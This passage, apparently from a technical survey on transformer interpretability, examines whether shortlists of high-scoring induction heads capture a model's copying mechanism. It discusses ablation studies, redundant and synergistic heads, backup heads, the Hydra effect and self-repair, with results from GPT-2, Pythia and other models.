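Giving each head only one label also lowers recall, which is why Xu screens every head for induction. L11H14 in Pythia 410M, for example, has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction, so labeling it by its strongest pattern would make it a first-token head. But its induction selectivity is more than twice the threshold of 50, and ablating it alone halves the model's performance on induction.

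The screen of all heads found 11 induction heads in Pythia 410M. Xu had earlier ranked the model's heads by how much their outputs varied over training and examined only the top 30. Those 30 included only three of the 11 and left out the head with the highest induction selectivity in the model. Labelling each head by its strongest pattern reduced the count further, because induction was the strongest pattern for only one of the 30. Extending the list to 80 heads did not add another.

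### The case for a shortlist

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to start from a shortlist. The induction score takes little compute, even on large models. Crosbie and Shutova scored every head in Llama-3-8B and all 2,304 heads in InternLM2-20B using 1,000 tokens of input per model, made up of five random sequences of 50 tokens, each repeated four times. The score also needs no labelled data, because the repetition determines where a head should attend. By contrast, the score that Yin and Steinhardt use for function-vector heads requires dozens of tasks with known answers and a separate intervention on every head.

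A shortlist based on induction also starts from a mechanism that researchers already understand. A high score suggests what to test next, such as whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to and which earlier head supplies its keys. Xu's ranking by variety of output can show that a head is specialised, but not what it does.

The induction score can be informative well outside the setting where researchers compute it. Fedorchenko and Alumäe scored heads on random text, separately measured how much each head mattered for recognising speech, and compared the top 3% on each measure. The two lists shared 40% of their heads in Llama and Ministral and 33% in Gemma, while a random selection of heads from the same layers included only 4% to 9% of the speech list. Because the lists were equally long, the shared percentage is both the precision and the recall of the induction shortlist,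 which missed more than half of the heads that mattered most for speech.

Finally, a person can look at ten heads individually, which is rarely practical for a thousand. Şahin and colleagues did this and found that two of the top ten heads in their ordinary model lowered the logit of the token they were supposed to copy, as did six of the top ten in the model trained without a reward for copying.

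## How a circuit can be spread over heads that each look unimportant

A high induction score doesn't establish that the model needs a head for copying. To find that out, a researcher has to ablate the head and measure the result. With $F$ for performance, as before, the damage from ablating a set of heads $S$ is

$$D(S) = F(M) - F(M \setminus S)$$

For a single head $h$, this is $D(\{h\})$. In the examples below, damage is a percentage of what the model would lose if the behaviour disappeared, so 100% means no copying is left.

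Anyone who relies on a shortlist can make two separate mistakes. One is to treat a behavioural score as a measure of $D(\{h\})$. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which removing the tokens with the highest attention often changed little, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes caused complete failure. Ablating every head, one at a time, corrects this mistake.

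It is a mistake to assume that the damage from removing a set of heads follows from the damage caused by removing each one alone. Kadem and Zheng point out that an influential definition of faithful explanations makes this assumption by treating the effect of removing one component as independent of whether another is present. The assumption often fails in a transformer because later components respond nonlinearly to the sum of earlier heads' outputs.

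### Three toy cases

Suppose that 50 heads each contribute 2% of a model's copying and that their contributions add up. Then $D(S) = 2\% \times |S|$ for any set $S$ of these heads, so a shortlist of any five accounts for 10%, and a better score could not improve it. Five heads drawn at random from the 144 in GPT-2 small would include 1.7 of the 50 on average and do about 3.5% damage. The shortlist would do almost three times as much, so it would compare well with this random control even though it misses 90% of the circuit.

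Now suppose that only two heads, $a$ and $b$, do the copying, and that either is enough. Removing one of them does no damage, but removing both does 100% of the damage. A researcher who ablates heads one at a time would discard both. A researcher who shortlists $a$ but not $b$ would ablate the shortlist, find no damage, and might conclude that the model copies in some other way. Testing pairs doesn't solve the problem in general, because with three interchangeable heads, removing any two does no damage.

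Finally, suppose $a$ and $b$ work in series, as a previous-token head and an induction head do in the idealised circuit. Ablating either one does 100% damage, and ablating both does no more. If both are ablated, restoring only one recovers nothing.

The table compares the three arrangements for two heads, with the additive pair contributing 50% each.

| Arrangement | $D(\{a\})$ | $D(\{b\})$ | $D(\{a,b\})$ | Gain from restoring $a$ alone |
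|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Redundant (OR) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Series (AND) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last column follows from the others. Restoring $a$ when both heads are ablated gains $D(\{a,b\}) - D(\{b\})$, which is the value of $a$ when $b$ is absent. Removing $a$ from the intact model measures its value when $b$ is present. These two values are equal if the heads' effects are additive, but can otherwise differ completely.

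The measure of performance can also affect which arrangement a researcher finds. Suppose $a$ and $b$ each add 3 to the model's margin for the right token over a wrong one, and the rest of the model contributes −2. The margin is 4 with both heads, 1 with one and −2 with neither. The heads are additive in their effect on the margin but redundant for accuracy, because the model picks the right token with either head and fails only when both are missing.

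### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues treat these arrangements as logic gates and call the additive one an ADDER gate. Each gate describes the connections into one receiver rather than whole heads, so a head can belong to an OR gate at one receiver and an AND gate at another.

They built each gate in a one-layer model with two heads. In the AND and OR versions, each head outputs 1 unless ablated. In the ADDER version, the second head outputs 1.5. The heads' outputs add up to $x$, and a later function turns $x$ into the result:

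| Gate | Later function | Both heads | One head | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\max(0, x-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | $1-\max(0, 1-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | $\max(0, x)$ | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

The two heads are the same in the AND and OR versions and only the later function differs, so no score based on a head's attention pattern or output could distinguish the two cases.

Chen and colleagues then work out what an automated search would find. Noising starts from the intact model and removes connections. In the OR gate, a greedy search first removes $a$. The output stays at 1, so the search discards $a$ for good. It then removes $b$, the output falls to 0, and it keeps $b$. Searching in the opposite order would keep $a$ instead, so either way the search recovers only half the gate. A method that learns which connections to keep, with a penalty on their number, also ends up with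 one of the two, because keeping the second would increase the penalty without changing the output.

Fast methods that estimate every effect from gradients do worse. When both heads are active, $x = 2$, where the OR function is flat, so the gradient is zero for both heads. These methods therefore miss the whole gate.

Denoising starts from the corrupted run and has the same trouble with AND gates. Restoring $a$ alone changes nothing, so a greedy search discards $a$ but leaves its clean signal in place. Restoring $b$ then brings the behaviour back, and the search keeps only $b$. Gradients also fail here because the AND function is flat at $x = 0$. These results match the toy cases above. Both noising and denoising find additive heads if each contribution is large enough to detect, which a 2% contribution may not be.

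This also affects how circuits are tested. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest set of connections with the best faithfulness contains every AND and ADDER connection but only one from each OR gate. If completeness means that removing the circuit makes the behaviour collapse, the smallest set with the best completeness contains every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate. In the idealised induction circuit, a list with the induction head but without the previous-token head would pass this test, because removing the induction head alone stops the copying.

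They also looked for these gates in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing "John gave a drink to". For gates labelled AND, removing two connections into the same receiver did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one connection did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. This is weak confirmation, because they had assigned the labels by comparing noising with denoising, a comparison that already tests for much the same behaviour.

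Better support comes from the jobs that Wang and colleagues had worked out for the heads in this circuit. The AND gates mostly joined heads with different jobs. For example, an induction head needed input from both a previous-token head and a duplicate-token head, which attends to an earlier copy of the current token. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same job. In one of them, several induction heads fed the same S-inhibition head, so ablating one induction head should change little.

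ADDER gates contributed considerably more to the output than either of the other kinds. On this task, at least, testing one head at a time can detect much of the computation.

### Why one number per head is not enough

Ten heads have 1,024 subsets, and removing each subset can do a different amount of damage. Measuring the damage from removing each head alone can't determine all of these amounts unless the heads' effects combine in some simple way, such as by addition. A natural next step is to add a score for each pair of heads, positive if they achieve more together than separately and negative if they duplicate each other.

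Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove that common scores of this kind fail on a simple example. Take three random bits, and let the output be 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Replacing any bit with a coin toss makes the output a coin toss, so knowing one or two of the bits doesn't help predict the output without the third. One family of pair scores gives every pair zero, which hides the interaction completely. Another gives every pair either +1/4 or −1/4, depending on whether the output is 1 or 0. They state that the theorem covers this kind of example and is not a general impossibility result.

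Their alternative describes each head by three numbers. Let $g(h \mid C)$ be the gain from restoring head $h$ when the heads in $C$ are already working and the other heads under study are ablated. Then

$$U = \min_C g(h \mid C), \qquad R = g(h \mid \varnothing) - U, \qquad S_h = \max_C g(h \mid C) - g(h \mid \varnothing)$$

$U$ is the head's unique contribution, which it makes whatever the other heads do. $R$ is redundancy, the part of its solo value that other heads can make unnecessary. $S_h$ is synergy, the extra value it has when combined with the set of other heads that helps it most. In the toy cases, with full performance set to 1, each redundant head has $(U, R, S_h) = (0, 1, 0)$, each head in series has $(0, 0, 1)$, and each head in the additive pair has $(0.5, 0, 0)$.

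Aghilar and colleagues tried this on ten heads from the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. They ran all 1,024 combinations, using mean ablation and measuring the margin between the right name and the wrong one. With five samples of 30 prompts, this took about 21 minutes on one processor. Some of the results, in logits:

| Head | Job | Gain when restored alone | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
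|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4H11 | Previous token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.44 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.51 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| L9H9 | Copies the name | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| L10H0 | Copies the name | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |

L4H11 contributes nothing when restored alone, but it adds 0.44 to the margin when the right other heads are restored with it. L10H0 lowers the margin when restored alone and raises it by 0.78 with the best set of other heads. This makes sense for a head that copies names, because it depends on the S-inhibition heads to steer it away from the wrong name.

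Aghilar and colleagues' description of L4H11, L9H9 and L10H0 as nearly invisible to activation patching applies only to restoring a single head while the other nine are ablated. Removing a head from the intact model can detect heads that work in series, as the toy case shows. Wang and colleagues found L9H9 and L10H0 by noising, and both were among the three heads with the largest positive direct effects on the output.

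The experiment is stronger evidence that a head's importance depends on the state of the other heads. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to all 26 heads in the circuit, the gain from restoring L8H6 alone fell from 0.47 to 0.02. The head and task were the same, but 25 other heads were ablated instead of nine.

A pair of heads can be redundant in one context and synergistic in another, and a single signed score cannot represent both. Aghilar and colleagues therefore take each pair's largest synergy and largest redundancy over all contexts. For the three heads that copy names, the averages over pairs were 0.27 for synergy and 0.17 for redundancy.

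They also conclude that heads with the same job are mostly interchangeable, but their ten-head results don't support this. In those results, synergy exceeded redundancy both among the name-copying heads and among the S-inhibition heads. With all 26 heads, redundancy narrowly exceeded synergy in both groups. The strongest redundancy in the ten-head experiment was between two heads with different jobs, L5H5 and the duplicate-token head L3H0. Both can signal that a name has occurred before, but they attend to different positions to do so.

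Three numbers per head are still not enough to reconstruct all 1,024 results. We can tell from L4H11's synergy of 0.46 that it depends on other heads, but not which ones.

### Removing heads singly and jointly

Before anyone had described induction heads, researchers knew that many heads look dispensable. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zero-ablated heads in an English-to-French translation model and in BERT, a model for classifying and analysing text. The translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, has 96 self-attention heads. Removing a single head changed translation quality significantly in only eight cases, and in four of those quality improved.

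In many layers of the English-to-French translation model, keeping only the best head caused no significant loss. But in the last layer where the French output attends to the English input, cutting 16 heads to one lowered the model's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 13.56 points from 36.05.

Michel and colleagues then removed heads from the whole model in steps of 10%, starting with those with the lowest estimated importance, based on gradients. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT without noticeably hurting performance. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

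It is fairer to judge the interaction between heads from the encoder alone. Comparing the eight significant heads out of 96 with the 20% limit would exaggerate it, because that limit applies to all the attention in the translation model, including the more sensitive layers that connect the two languages. The 96 single-head changes that Michel and colleagues report sum to a gain of about 2.5 points. If these effects simply added up, the model would translate better with no encoder self-attention at all. But when Michel and colleagues pruned 80% of these heads, the score fell to around 30, a loss of about six points.

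They also tried removing heads in order of single-head damage, but this worked less well than the gradient-based order. However, the gradient-based estimate also gives each head a single score, so its advantage isn't evidence that it captures interactions between heads.

Early in training, an effect may more often be the sum of small contributions from many heads. Michel and colleagues removed heads from a smaller German-to-English model at different points in its training. After the first two passes through the data, performance fell in a straight line as they removed heads, which suggests that most heads mattered about equally. By the tenth pass, the heads differed more in importance, and the researchers could remove up to 40% of them while keeping 85% to 90% of the model's score.

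### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the best-known case of redundancy between heads while checking whether they had missed anything. In GPT-2 small, three heads they called name movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) copy the right name to the output. When they ablated all three together, the margin for the right name, originally 3.56 logits, fell by only about 0.2, or 5%.

They then looked for heads that now wrote the name directly to the output, and called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. Only four of these behaved much like name movers before the ablation. Two others attended to both names equally and copied both, one attended more to the first mention of the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

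Backup heads complicate the OR case, because their ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal their role. An ablation of one backup head in the intact model tests it when the name movers are working and there is little for it to do. Wang and colleagues therefore judged each head in their circuit by what it adds to the damage after some other set $K$ is gone. In the notation used here, this is

$$D(K \cup \{h\}) - D(K)$$

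although they computed it within the circuit instead of the whole model. For most heads, a suitable $K$ was the other heads with the same job. Every head then contributed at least 1% of the original margin.

The MLPs in the same model showed a similar pattern on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues could remove any one MLP except the first without seriously harming performance on the task, but when they removed all the MLPs after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

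Wang and colleagues note that training is unlikely to produce two perfectly redundant components. Redundancy on a narrow task is easier to explain, because two heads can do the same thing on one kind of prompt and different things elsewhere. Repeated random tokens are a very narrow kind of prompt, so heads that are interchangeable there may have separate uses in ordinary text.

### The Hydra effect

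Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads arise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the model learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't required for backup behaviour, though it may encourage it.

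McGrath and colleagues used prompts about facts, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the direct contribution and may break later layers as well.

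Two kinds of change compensated for ablating an attention layer. In the examples in "The Hydra Effect", a later attention layer contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This effect is named after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some later MLPs had also been lowering the answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

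The compensation was only partial. McGrath and colleagues also ablated whole attention layers, so their results don't show how individual heads share the work.

### Self-repair after removing one head

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) repeated the comparison for individual heads on general text, in seven models ranging from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to one with 7 billion. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3, which comes from later parts of the model.

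Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the repair was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair involves no backup at all. Before producing logits, the model rescales the final residual stream in a step called LayerNorm, which divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. If $\sigma$ is the divisor before the ablation and $\sigma'$ the divisor after it, then

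$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect and this is the only response to the ablation. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 directly, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. The first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

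Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. Among the tokens where one head in the last layer of Pythia 160M mattered most, $\sigma/\sigma'$ was above 1 on about 91% with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed during the experiment.

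Another mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose an early head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The copy-suppression head L10H7 in GPT-2 small works on the same principle, since it has less to suppress when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues used this to explain part of the model's backup behaviour.

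Anti-erasure and redundancy both make the damage from ablating one head smaller than that head's direct effect, but they differ under joint ablation. In the anti-erasure example, removing the head and the neuron together does $0.3x$ of damage, the same as removing the head alone, so the single-head ablation measured the head's net contribution correctly. In the OR case, removing both heads does damage that removing either one alone does not. A gap between a head's direct effect and its ablation damage is therefore not enough to show that another head does the same job.

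Rushing and Nanda speculate that true backups might exist because many heads across several layers can do the same job. The first head whose input shows that the job is not yet done would do it, and its output would record that the job is done. If a researcher ablated that head, the record would be missing and a later head would do the job instead. Backup behaviour would then follow from the way the model builds up its prediction in small steps, and training need not have prepared the model for damage.

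Rushing and Nanda also give a reason not to worry too much about self-repair. A circuit search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. If self-repair hides half of a large effect, the component still stands out. This is a good argument when importance is concentrated in a few heads and the repair is incomplete. It doesn't apply to additive spread, where no head stands out to begin with, or to complete redundancy. Rushing and Nanda warn that repair can be complete on narrow sets of prompts.

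### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians choosing variables for a prediction face much the same choice between ranking items one at a time and testing sets. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, explain that ranking $n$ variables takes only $n$ scores and a sort, and is less prone to overfitting than a search through many subsets. They recommend ranking as a first filter when there are too many variables to do anything else, and as a baseline otherwise.

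A variable with no predictive value alone can still help when combined with others. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and the task is to predict whether the results differ. Knowing one result leaves the odds at 50:50, but knowing both always gives the answer. Ranking variables by how well each predicts alone would therefore place each coin level with noise.

Variables that look redundant can also work better together. In one of their examples, two groups have their centres at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and each variable has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Using either variable alone puts about 16% of cases in the wrong group. Averaging the two cancels some of the noise and reduces the error to about 8%, even though the second variable seems to repeat the first. If the noise in the two variables were perfectly correlated, the second would add nothing.

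Guyon and Elisseeff distinguish between finding a set of variables that predicts well and finding every relevant variable. A set that predicts well can leave out relevant variables that duplicate others. This resembles the difference between a faithful circuit and a complete one. Leaving out duplicates is an advantage for a statistician who only wants predictions, but it gives a researcher who wants to know how a model copies only part of the answer.

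The comparison is limited because a statistician can fit a new model to each set of variables, whereas a language model is not retrained after ablation. Aghilar and colleagues point out that retraining shows what a new model could learn from a subset, while ablation shows what the existing model uses. Some of the damage measured by ablation may also come from activations that never occurred in training.

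## How much copying the highest-scoring heads account for

Ablating a shortlist of heads shows how much a model's copying depends on them. Checking whether the shortlist misses important heads also requires a different set to compare it with. In six models, Wang compared the five heads with the highest induction scores with a larger group found from the model's weights. Removing the five heads destroyed 61% of the copying in GPT-2 small, but less than 5% in the next two sizes of GPT-2.

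### Grouping heads by their weights

The grouping starts from a measure of how well one component's output fits another's input. If a writer adds to the residual stream through a matrix $W$ and a reader takes from it through a matrix $R$, their coupling coefficient is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the writer uses only directions that the reader ignores, $RW$ is zero and so is $C$. Wang shows that the square of $C$ is a weighted average:

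$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Here $q_\ell$ is the share of the writer's strength in its $\ell$-th output direction, $p_k$ is the share of the reader's sensitivity in its $k$-th input direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between those directions. $C$ is high only when the writer's strongest directions line up with the reader's most sensitive ones. For randomly oriented components, $C^2$ averages $1/d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the residual stream. This is 1/768 in GPT-2 small.

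A head's output can enter a later head's keys, queries or values, so each pair of heads in different layers has three possible connections, each measured by a coefficient. GPT-2 small has 9,504 such pairs and therefore 28,512 possible connections. Nearly half of these have coefficients at least two standard deviations above chance, so exceeding chance is too weak a criterion. Wang kept only connections that were unusually strong for their type and for the number of layers they span, which left 1,051.

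A standard clustering algorithm then sorted 133 of the 144 heads into communities, which are groups with more connections inside them than between them. It found five communities of 19 to 38 heads, and one of these, with 30 heads, contained all five induction heads. Five heads drawn at random from the 133 would all be in the same community only about 0.2% of the time, but the induction heads are not a random draw, because all five connect strongly to L4H11. The communities changed somewhat between runs, but the five induction heads stayed together in all ten.

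The weights show which heads could communicate but not which ones do on a given text, so Wang ablated the community of 30 to test whether copying depended on it. The algorithm drew the community's boundary without behavioural data, but Wang chose this community because it contained the induction heads. Wang did not ablate the other four communities for comparison.

### What each part contributes in GPT-2 small

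Wang measured copying by the induction gain, which is the model's average loss on a block of 128 random tokens minus its average loss on an exact copy of that block. GPT-2 small has a loss of 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the copy, so its gain is 12.40. If an ablation reduces the gain to zero, the model no longer benefits from the repetition.

Wang ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average over all prompts and positions of the same kind of repeated text. For comparison, Wang ablated five random sets of heads for each set tested, each with as many heads in each layer as the tested set.

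| Heads ablated | Number | Gain destroyed | Median of random sets | Highest random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other 24 community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Community without the top five | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The shortlist is useful for finding a few heads that matter for copying. It contains 3.5% of the model's heads, and removing them does about 120 times as much damage to copying as removing a typical random set of five. Removing them also does little harm elsewhere, raising the loss on ordinary text by 0.09 nats, compared with 0.51 for the whole community.

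But removing the other 25 heads destroyed more of the gain than removing these five did, so the five are not the whole copying mechanism.

Among those 25 heads, removing L4H11 alone destroys 1.9% of the gain and removing the other 24 destroys 13.5%, which adds up to 15.4%, but removing all 25 together destroys 72.9%. This resembles the redundant toy case, in which the model can lose either part but not both. One possible explanation is that some of the 24 can provide enough previous-token information when L4H11 is missing.

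The top five and the other 25 show the opposite pattern. The effects of removing each group separately add up to 133.7%, above the 94.7% for removing the whole community. This is closer to the toy case with two heads in series, where removing either one stops the same process. When Wang removed the 25 heads and left the five induction heads in place, nearly three quarters of the gain disappeared. That would make sense if the five depend on information from the 25.

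Wang describes the 25 heads as redundant machinery that methods for identifying single heads miss. That description could fit heads that supply information to the induction heads, or heads that do some copying of their own. Measuring the five heads' attention after removing the 25 would help distinguish these possibilities. The five should stop attending to the right token if the 25 supply their keys, but their attention should change much less if the 25 mainly copy.

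The 24 heads may have destroyed no more of the gain (13.5%) than a random group of that size would. One of the five random sets used for comparison destroyed 36.1%, perhaps because it happened to include some of the induction heads. Wang calls the 25 heads individually near-inert, but this comparison includes a separate effect only for L4H11.

A shortlist of heads also leaves out the MLPs. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons by how strongly they couple into the five induction heads. Ablating the top 100 neurons removed 0.6% of the gain, the top 300 removed 3.4%, and the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random sets of 1,000. The damage grew faster than the number of neurons, even though each step added more weakly coupled ones. Some of the support for copying is therefore spread so thinly across neurons that ablating them one at a time would probably miss it.

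### The same comparison in larger models

Wang repeated the procedure in five more models, using communities identified from each model's own weights. The table gives the share of the gain destroyed. "Same layers" is the median for random sets with as many heads in each layer as the community has, and "any layer" is the median for sets of the same size drawn from outside the community.

| Model | Community size | Top five | Community without top five | Whole community | Random, same layers | Random, any layer |
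|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

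Removing the top five heads has the least effect in GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, though the percentages understate that effect. In GPT-2-medium, removing them raises the loss on the copy from 0.20 to 0.62, so the (geometric) average probability of the correct token falls from 82% to 54%. In GPT-2-large, it falls from 79% to 55%. These changes look small when measured by the gain because a model that can't copy at all has a loss above 12. Both models clearly still copy without their top five heads, but less confidently.

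In GPT-2-medium, removing the five heads destroys 4.7% of the copying, removing the other 42 destroys 75.4%, and removing all 47 destroys 93.4%. This is fairly close to the additive toy case, with one part much larger than the other and some redundancy between them, since the joint loss is about 13 points more than the sum of the separate losses. The 42 heads may themselves be redundant with each other or work in series, but Wang did not subdivide them as in GPT-2 small.

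The communities are also incomplete. In Pythia-160m, the community contains only three of the top five heads. Removing those three destroys 18.5% of the gain, while removing all five destroys 60.0%, so the two omitted heads matter a great deal, at least once the other three are gone.

In three of the models, the random sets did so much damage that the result for the community is hard to interpret:

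- **GPT-Neo-125M.** Random sets of 32 heads destroyed 63.5% or 97.1% of the gain, depending on how Wang chose them. The model is so easily disrupted that the community's 101.3% says little about those particular heads. Wang reports this model as a caveat instead of as evidence.
- **GPT-2-large.** The community includes a quarter of the model's heads, and random sets of that size destroyed 20% to 24% of the gain. Removing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, a sign of general damage. The copy then became harder to predict than the first block, which is why the share destroyed exceeds 100%.
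- **Pythia-2.8B.** The community holds more than half the heads in 17 of the layers, so no random set from the same layers can avoid it. In the sets Wang used, 222 of the 443 heads came from the community itself, and these sets destroyed 90.5% of the gain.

The other control for Pythia-2.8B is more useful. Removing 443 of the 581 heads outside the community reduced the gain by only 2.9%, so those heads seem to contribute very little to copying. Still, the community contains 43% of the model's heads, which is too many for it to explain how the model copies.

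These problems affect the comparison with the community more than the result for the shortlist, because the low figures for the top five heads in GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large don't depend on how Wang drew the communities.

### Too few heads or the wrong heads

The shortlist in this study always has five heads, while the set it is compared with has between 22 and 439, even after Wang removes the top five from it. Two things could explain why the larger set does more damage. K may have been too small, in which case adding the next heads in the ranking would have made up the difference. Or some heads that matter may have low induction scores, in which case a longer shortlist would still leave them out.

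Wang's experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. They show that ablating the community does more damage than ablating the same number of random heads, but the 30 heads with the highest induction scores would be a much stronger comparison. A fair test in GPT-2 small would ablate those 30 and compare the damage with the community's 94.7%. Damage close to that would mean the main problem was selecting only five heads, while damage near 61% would mean the induction score was missing the heads that matter. A useful second test would ablate only the heads ranked 6 to 30 and compare the result with ablating the 25 other community heads.

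Five heads are probably too few for larger models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) measured induction scores on 64 random tokens repeated once, and found that ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 heads scoring above 0.3. A top-five list would leave out most of these. Models in the same study with a built-in copying component had only four heads above 0.3 but copied better, so the number of high-scoring heads doesn't measure how well a model copies.

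The score is also open to doubt because no shortlist of reasonable size K would include L4H11. Leaving this head out would hardly change the result of ablating the shortlist, since removing it alone does only 1.9% damage. The omission would matter more if the shortlist were meant to explain how the copying works.

### Moving down the ranking

Xu comes closer to testing the choice of K. Xu zero-ablated every head above each of several induction-selectivity thresholds and counted how often the model's top prediction was still B on the 2,000 "A B … A" sequences from the selectivity screen. The last column converts Xu's percentages into numbers of sequences.

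| Model | Threshold | Heads removed | Accuracy | Correct out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | none | 0 | 3.7% | 74 |
| | 100 | 8 | 0.10% | 2 |
| | 50 | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| Pythia 1B | none | 0 | 4.05% | 81 |
| | 50 | 3 | 0.25% | 5 |
| | 30 | 6 | 0.05% | 1 |
| | 10 | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| OLMo 1B | none | 0 | 1.00% | 20 |
| | 100 | 2 | 0.05% | 1 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | none | 0 | 4.80% | 96 |
| | 50 | 4 | 0% | 0 |

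In each model, disabling a few heads with high induction selectivity stops nearly all the correct predictions. This is the best evidence here for using a shortlist, as long as its length, K, suits the model. A top-five list would be long enough for OLMo 1B and OLMoE, but it would leave out six of the 11 heads needed for Pythia 410M.

In Pythia 410M, the induction score also did better than Xu's spectral ranking, which orders heads by how varied their output is. The top 30 heads in the spectral ranking included only three of the 11, and removing the top six from the model lowered accuracy only from 3.7% to 2.1%.

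Xu concludes that OLMo 1B relies on two very specialised heads, while Pythia 1B spreads induction over six or more. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it seem. In Pythia 1B, the results of removing three heads and removing 11 differ by five sequences out of 2,000. In OLMo 1B, the whole ability amounts to 20 correct sequences.

The baselines are probably this low because a single repeated pair gives the model little evidence that the text will repeat, compared with a long copied block. Accuracy is also a coarse measure because it counts only cases where B is the top prediction. It can be zero even when the earlier pair raises B's probability.

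The random controls add some uncertainty. In OLMoE, removing the same number of random heads from the same layers cut accuracy from 4.8% to 1.3%, a drop nearly three quarters as large as the one from removing the selected heads. In OLMo 1B, removing random heads raised accuracy from 1.0% to 2.2%. The results of such controls can also vary widely between random draws.

Bajaj and colleagues went much further down the ranking in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word at the middle of the list. They then measured the probability of the word that had followed it the first time, while removing up to 300 heads in order of induction score. For the instruction-tuned versions of three of the models, the results were:

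| Heads removed | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0430 | 0.0042 | 0.0035 |
| 10 | 0.0359 | 0.0014 | 0.0026 |
| 30 | 0.0322 | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |
| 100 | 0.0142 | 0.0002 | 0.0016 |
| 300 | 0.0149 | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |

In Mistral, removing ten heads does little to locate the copying, and the probability was still falling between 30 and 100 heads removed. The decline was uneven, dropping to 0.0244 with 20 heads removed before the probability rose again. Removing random heads instead usually raised the probability. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability stayed near 0.0006 whatever was removed, so there was little copying to study.

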